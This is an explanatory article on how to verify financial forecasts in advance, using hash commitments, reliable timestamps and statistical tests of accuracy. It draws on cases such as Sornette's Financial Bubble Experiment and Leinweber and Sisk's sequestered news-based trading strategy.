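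Before hashing a short forecast, the forecaster should add a new long random string to the text, and reveal both afterwards. Otherwise, if the text is only "up", a reader can hash "up" and "down" and see which one matches. According to the course notes *cryptographic hash function* (2018), the string must come from a range so wide that no particular value is likely.

The hash function must also make it practically impossible to find two texts with the same hash. In November 2007, Stevens, Lenstra and de Weger announced in *Predicting the winner of the 2008 US Presidential Elections* that a PlayStation 3 had predicted the winner, and they published a hash as proof. They had prepared twelve documents, each naming a different winner, including Barack Obama and John McCain. All twelve had the same hash under MD5, an older function with known weaknesses. After the election they could have revealed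 the correct document and thrown away the rest.

*Herding Hash Functions and the Nostradamus Attack* (Kelsey and Kohno, 2006) had described a financial version. A forecaster publishes an MD5 hash early in the year and claims that it covers the year-end closing price of every share in the S&P 500. In January he reveals a document that matches the hash and contains the exact prices, followed by rambling prophecies. He added the prices after the year ended and chose the rambling text to make the hash match. The paper's general method would take about 2⁸⁷ steps against MD5 and about 2¹⁷² against SHA-256, which is far beyond any computer. NIST (2022), the US standards agency, recommends the SHA-2 family, which includes SHA-256, or the newer SHA-3.

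A hash also needs a reliable date. A timestamping company can sign the hash together with the time, but Fassbender notes in a draft internet standard that the timestamp then depends on the company keeping its signing key secure and staying in operation. OpenTimestamps, a free tool described in *A timestamping proof standard*, instead records hashes through the Bitcoin blockchain, which thousands of computers store.

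To show that they aren't hiding contradictory forecasts, forecasters can announce in advance how many forecasts they will make and the one place they will post the hashes, number each hash, and count any forecast they never reveal as wrong.

### The Financial Bubble Experiment

The physicist Didier Sornette and his group at ETH Zurich began a public test of this kind in November 2009. They believe a financial bubble can be recognized while it is growing, because buyers imitate one another and the price rises faster than exponentially. Their formula has seven adjustable numbers, including the date the bubble ends. Each week they scanned thousands of price series for stretches that fit the formula.

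In *The Financial Bubble Experiment* (2009), Sornette, Woodard and colleagues wrote each forecast in a file, published only the file's hash on a public archive that dated every version, and promised to release all the files on a fixed day about six months later. They kept the forecasts sealed partly because of concerns about liability and speculation. They started with MD5 hashes and added SHA-2 hashes four days later, after concerns that MD5 was weak.

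The first round covered four assets. The table gives the dates between which the group put a 60 percent probability on the bubble's end.

| Asset | Forecast window | What happened by late April 2010 | The group's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazilian share index | 27 Oct to 29 Nov 2009 | Growth stopped, and the index later fell 11% | Bubble ended as forecast |
| Gold | 5 Nov 2009 to 25 Feb 2010 | Fell 13% in 68 days | Bubble ended as forecast |
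| European corporate bond index | 27 Oct 2009 to 16 Jan 2010 | Growth had slowed from 20% to 9.1% a year | Bubble ended before the forecast |
| Cotton | 31 Dec 2009 to 16 Mar 2010 | Fell 12% in 32 days, then recovered | Unclear |

The group revealed every forecast, as promised, and reported the bond index and cotton results candidly. Swissinfo's *Test may burst myth around financial bubbles* was more favorable, reporting that all four assets had clearly changed course within the window or shortly before it.

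The weak point was the scoring rule. Sornette and colleagues acknowledged that they had not defined success precisely and left this for later work. They also had not calculated how often chance alone would produce a hit. Falls of 11 to 13 percent are not rare, since a price with no drift and a volatility of 20 percent a year has a largest fall over six months that averages roughly 15 percent. The group also looked at growth rates and the share of rising days, but did not state beforehand what result would count as failure.

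Two more rounds followed. Sornette, Woodard and colleagues (2010), in *The Financial Bubble Experiment*, sealed forecasts for seven assets in May 2010 and opened them in November. Under the same title, Woodard, Sornette and Fedorovsky (2010) covered 27 assets and gave 25 of them a window for the bubble's end. Using scores they called "somewhat subjective", they gave 24 of the 27 the top mark for correctly identifying a bubble, and at least 15 of the 25 the top mark for timing. But at least 21 of the 27 assets had a major correction within three days of 10 November 2010, the last day of data used for the forecasts. Most of the successes therefore probably reflect a single event that affected many markets at once.

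The researchers had focused on moderate bubbles because great ones end only once or twice a decade, too rarely to test within an academic career. *Clarifications to Questions and Criticisms on the Johansen-Ledoit-Sornette Financial Bubble Model* (Sornette, Woodard and colleagues, 2011) also limits what the model covers. It classifies 25 of 49 extreme price falls as the ends of bubbles and 22 as the result of outside events that the model can't predict. This classification may well be right, but a forward test needs a rule for telling the two apart before a crash. Otherwise the forecasters can blame any crash they missed on outside events.

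### A strategy set aside for later prices

David Leinweber, who found the butter rule, and Jacob Sisk ran a simpler test. They presented a trading strategy at a conference and said that in six months they would publish its results on data that did not yet exist. Bailey and colleagues report that Leinweber and Sisk called this "model sequestration". The audience served as witnesses, which works only if the talk described the rules fully enough for them to notice any change.

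The strategy used a news service's computer ratings of how positive or negative each story was. *US Portfolio Simulation Using News Analytic Signals* explains the idea behind such strategies: investors may take days to digest a large amount of strongly good or bad news. LeCompte's *Watsonizing Financial Markets?* reports that Leinweber and Sisk developed the rules on data from 2003 to 2009. A share qualified if it had at least four new stories in a day and that day's news ranked among the most extreme 5 percent of good or bad days. The strategy held each position for 20 days, or closed it early after a 5 percent loss or a 20 percent gain.

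In the first nine months of 2010 the strategy beat the S&P 500 by 11.5 percentage points after trading costs. Part of this period may have been an ordinary hold-out, since the announced wait was six months. The choice of benchmark also made the lead larger. LeCompte notes that the strategy earned most from smaller companies, and that a fund holding equal amounts of each S&P 500 share returned 8.1 percent over the same months, compared with 3.5 percent for an ordinary index fund. Against the equal-weight fund, the lead would be about 7 points at most.

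Nine months is also too short to rule out luck. The strategy had lost about 60 percent from its peak in the earlier data, so its return could plausibly differ from the index's by 20 percentage points in a typical year. If so, a version with no predictive skill would still beat the index by 11.5 points or more in about a quarter of nine-month periods.

### How many forecasts a test needs

A test of direction forecasts should rarely pass a worthless method and usually pass a good one. A common standard is a 5 percent chance of passing a method that is no better than the benchmark, and an 80 percent chance, called the power, of passing one as accurate as claimed. If the benchmark's accuracy is *p*₀ and the claimed accuracy is *p*₁, the number of independent forecasts needed is about

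*n* = [ (1.645 × √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.842 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))) / (*p*₁ − *p*₀) ]²

Luck alone puts a result more than 1.645 standard errors above its expected value 5 percent of the time, and more than 0.842 standard errors above it 20 percent of the time.

| Claimed accuracy | Benchmark | Forecasts needed | At one per trading day | At one per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | 153 | 7 months | 3 years |
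| 55% | 50% | 620 | 2.5 years | 12 years |
| 55% | 53% | 3,850 | 15 years | 74 years |

Halving the gap between method and benchmark roughly quadruples the number of forecasts needed. The last row matters for share indexes, which rise on more than half of all days. A forecaster would need most of a career to show an advantage of two percentage points over always predicting "up". The pass mark for the 620-forecast test is 331 correct, or 53.4 percent.

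A large claimed advantage can be tested with few forecasts. The seller who advertised 82 percent accuracy would need about 20 to show an advantage over always predicting "up", which is right 54 percent of the time. The pass mark would be 15 correct. The test takes a month, so the seller has little excuse for not having run it.

### Ten forecasts that count as two or three

These numbers are valid only if each forecast succeeds or fails independently of the others. Forecasting ten shares a day would complete the 620-forecast test in 62 days, but the forecasts generally wouldn't be independent, because shares tend to rise and fall together. Two shares whose daily returns have a correlation of 0.5 move in the same direction on about two days out of three.

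Suppose the forecaster has no skill and says "up" for all ten. If the shares moved independently, the number of correct forecasts would typically differ from five by about 1.6, and all ten would be right on one day in 1,024. With the correlation of 0.5, the typical difference is 3.2 and all ten are right on one day in 11, because a good day for the market makes nearly every forecast correct at once.

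If *r* is the correlation between the outcomes of two forecasts (1 when right and 0 when wrong), then *k* forecasts carry as much information as

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

independent ones. Here *r* is one-third, because the outcomes match two-thirds of the time, so ten forecasts count as 10 / (1 + 3), or 2.5. A hundred shares would count as only 2.9. The test would take about 248 days instead of 62. A forecaster can reduce the problem by predicting which shares will beat the others, since a general rise then helps some forecasts and hurts others. The judge can also avoid it by giving each day a single score and counting days instead of forecasts.

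### Stopping when the result looks good

A forecaster who checks the score during the test may be tempted to stop and announce success when the score is high. If the forecaster applies the usual 5 percent test to a worthless method at ten evenly spaced points and stops at the first pass, the method's chance of passing rises from 5 to about 17 percent. If the forecaster can keep forecasting and checking indefinitely, the method is certain to pass eventually, because its score will at some point rise far enough above average by chance.

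The simplest solution is to fix the number of forecasts in advance and score them once. This can take longer than necessary, since a method may be clearly good or bad well before the end. Sequential tests allow early looks by requiring stronger evidence at them. Under a design by the statisticians O'Brien and Fleming, common in medical trials, a forecaster could check after 124, 248, 372, 496 and 620 forecasts, and stop if the number correct were at least 22 more than half of those made so far. That means 84 out of 124 at the first look and 332 out of 620 at the last, one more than the single test requires. The overall chance of passing a worthless method stays at about 5 percent.

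A test based on the work of the statistician Abraham Wald lets a judge check the results after every forecast. To compare 55 percent accuracy with 50 percent, the judge starts with a score of 1, multiplies it by 1.1 (0.55 / 0.50) after each correct forecast and by 0.9 (0.45 / 0.50) after each wrong one. The method passes if the score reaches 20 and fails if it falls to 0.2. A worthless method is right half the time, so its score stays at 1 on average and has at most a 1 in 20 chance of reaching 20. A method with 55 percent accuracy passes about 80 percent of the time. Reaching a verdict takes about 420 forecasts on average for a method with 55 percent accuracy and about 280 for a worthless one.

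Both designs need forecasts that are independent of one another. The judge also has to count a test as a failure if the forecaster abandons it halfway. Otherwise, forecasters could drop their bad tests and publish only the good ones.

### When publishing changes the price

A forecast can come true because people read it. If a forecaster with a million followers posts "buy", the followers' orders may push the price up that afternoon. CXO Advisory describes a similar pattern after news stories in *The Wall Street Journal*, where an initial jump in the share price typically reverses over the next several weeks. A one-day forecast could look correct because of such a jump alone.

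Testers can avoid this problem by publishing only a hash of the forecast until its horizon has passed. This doesn't work for a service whose subscribers receive the signal at once. For such a service, the judge can measure from the price available to subscribers some time after the signal went out, say an hour later, so that the jump their own orders caused does not count.

Some forecasters object that publishing would destroy their edge. McLean and Pontiff's finding that returns fell by more than half after publication supports this, but they studied published methods. In a forward test, the forecaster can publish a hash of the method instead of the method itself and reveal only old forecasts. A rival with enough old forecasts might still work out the rule, but revealing them in batches, as Sornette's group did, makes this harder. The risk of losing an edge is therefore a good reason to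 delay disclosure, but not to go without a record.

### When the market changes during the test

A method may fail a forward test even though it worked until recently, or pass by luck. Glasserman, Li and Mamaysky find in *Time Variation in the News-Returns Relationship* that the speed at which share prices react to news has varied substantially over time, so a strategy like Leinweber and Sisk's could work in some years and not in others.

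A longer test gives a method more time to lose accuracy. Suppose a method's accuracy declines steadily from 55 percent at the start of a 620-forecast test to 50 percent at the end. Its average accuracy is 52.5 percent, and its chance of passing is about 34 percent, compared with 80 percent if its accuracy had stayed at 55. Failing the test doesn't show that the pattern was never real, but the reason hardly matters to a buyer, because the method no longer works.

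Repeating the test is the best protection against luck. Among the 1,000 sellers in the earlier example, 40 skilled and 48 unskilled sellers passed a single test. If they take a second test on new prices, with a 5 percent error rate and 80 percent power, about 32 skilled and two or three unskilled sellers will pass again. More than nine in ten of those who pass twice are therefore skilled. This works only if their skill lasts through both tests.

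### "If it worked, they would not sell it"

The economist Silvio Borner made a version of this argument about the bubble experiment, telling Swissinfo that someone who could really predict bubbles should not be a professor but "become the richest man in the world". The argument is strong against large claims. A method that tripled its owner's money every year would turn $10,000 into about $590 million in ten years, if the owner could keep trading at that rate, and the owner would have little reason to sell subscriptions.

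This argument is weaker against small claims, because the owner may not have much capital. Suppose a method beats the market by 5 percentage points a year. Someone with $10,000 would gain an extra $500 a year, but 200 subscribers paying $50 a month would bring in $120,000 a year. The owner could try to raise money instead, but investors would reasonably ask for years of results first. Banks and fund managers also sell strategies because they earn fees on other people's money, whether or not the strategies are good.

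Sellers who say they are selling a trading pattern because its capacity is too small to make them rich should also limit the number of customers. A pattern in the shares of small companies might support only $1 million before the trader's own orders move the price enough to erase the gain. If 1,000 subscribers each put in $10,000, they bring ten times that amount, and most of them will buy after the price has already moved.

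A person can also know something true about prices without being able to profit from it. Borner pointed out that someone who bets against a bubble too early can lose everything, so Sornette's group could be right that a bubble exists and still be unable to make money from it.

When someone sells a prediction method instead of just trading on it, that is a reason for suspicion, and the suspicion should grow with the size of the claim. But it can't show whether the method works. A seller can answer the suspicion with a complete forward test, and anyone who sells signals already produces the forecasts the test needs.
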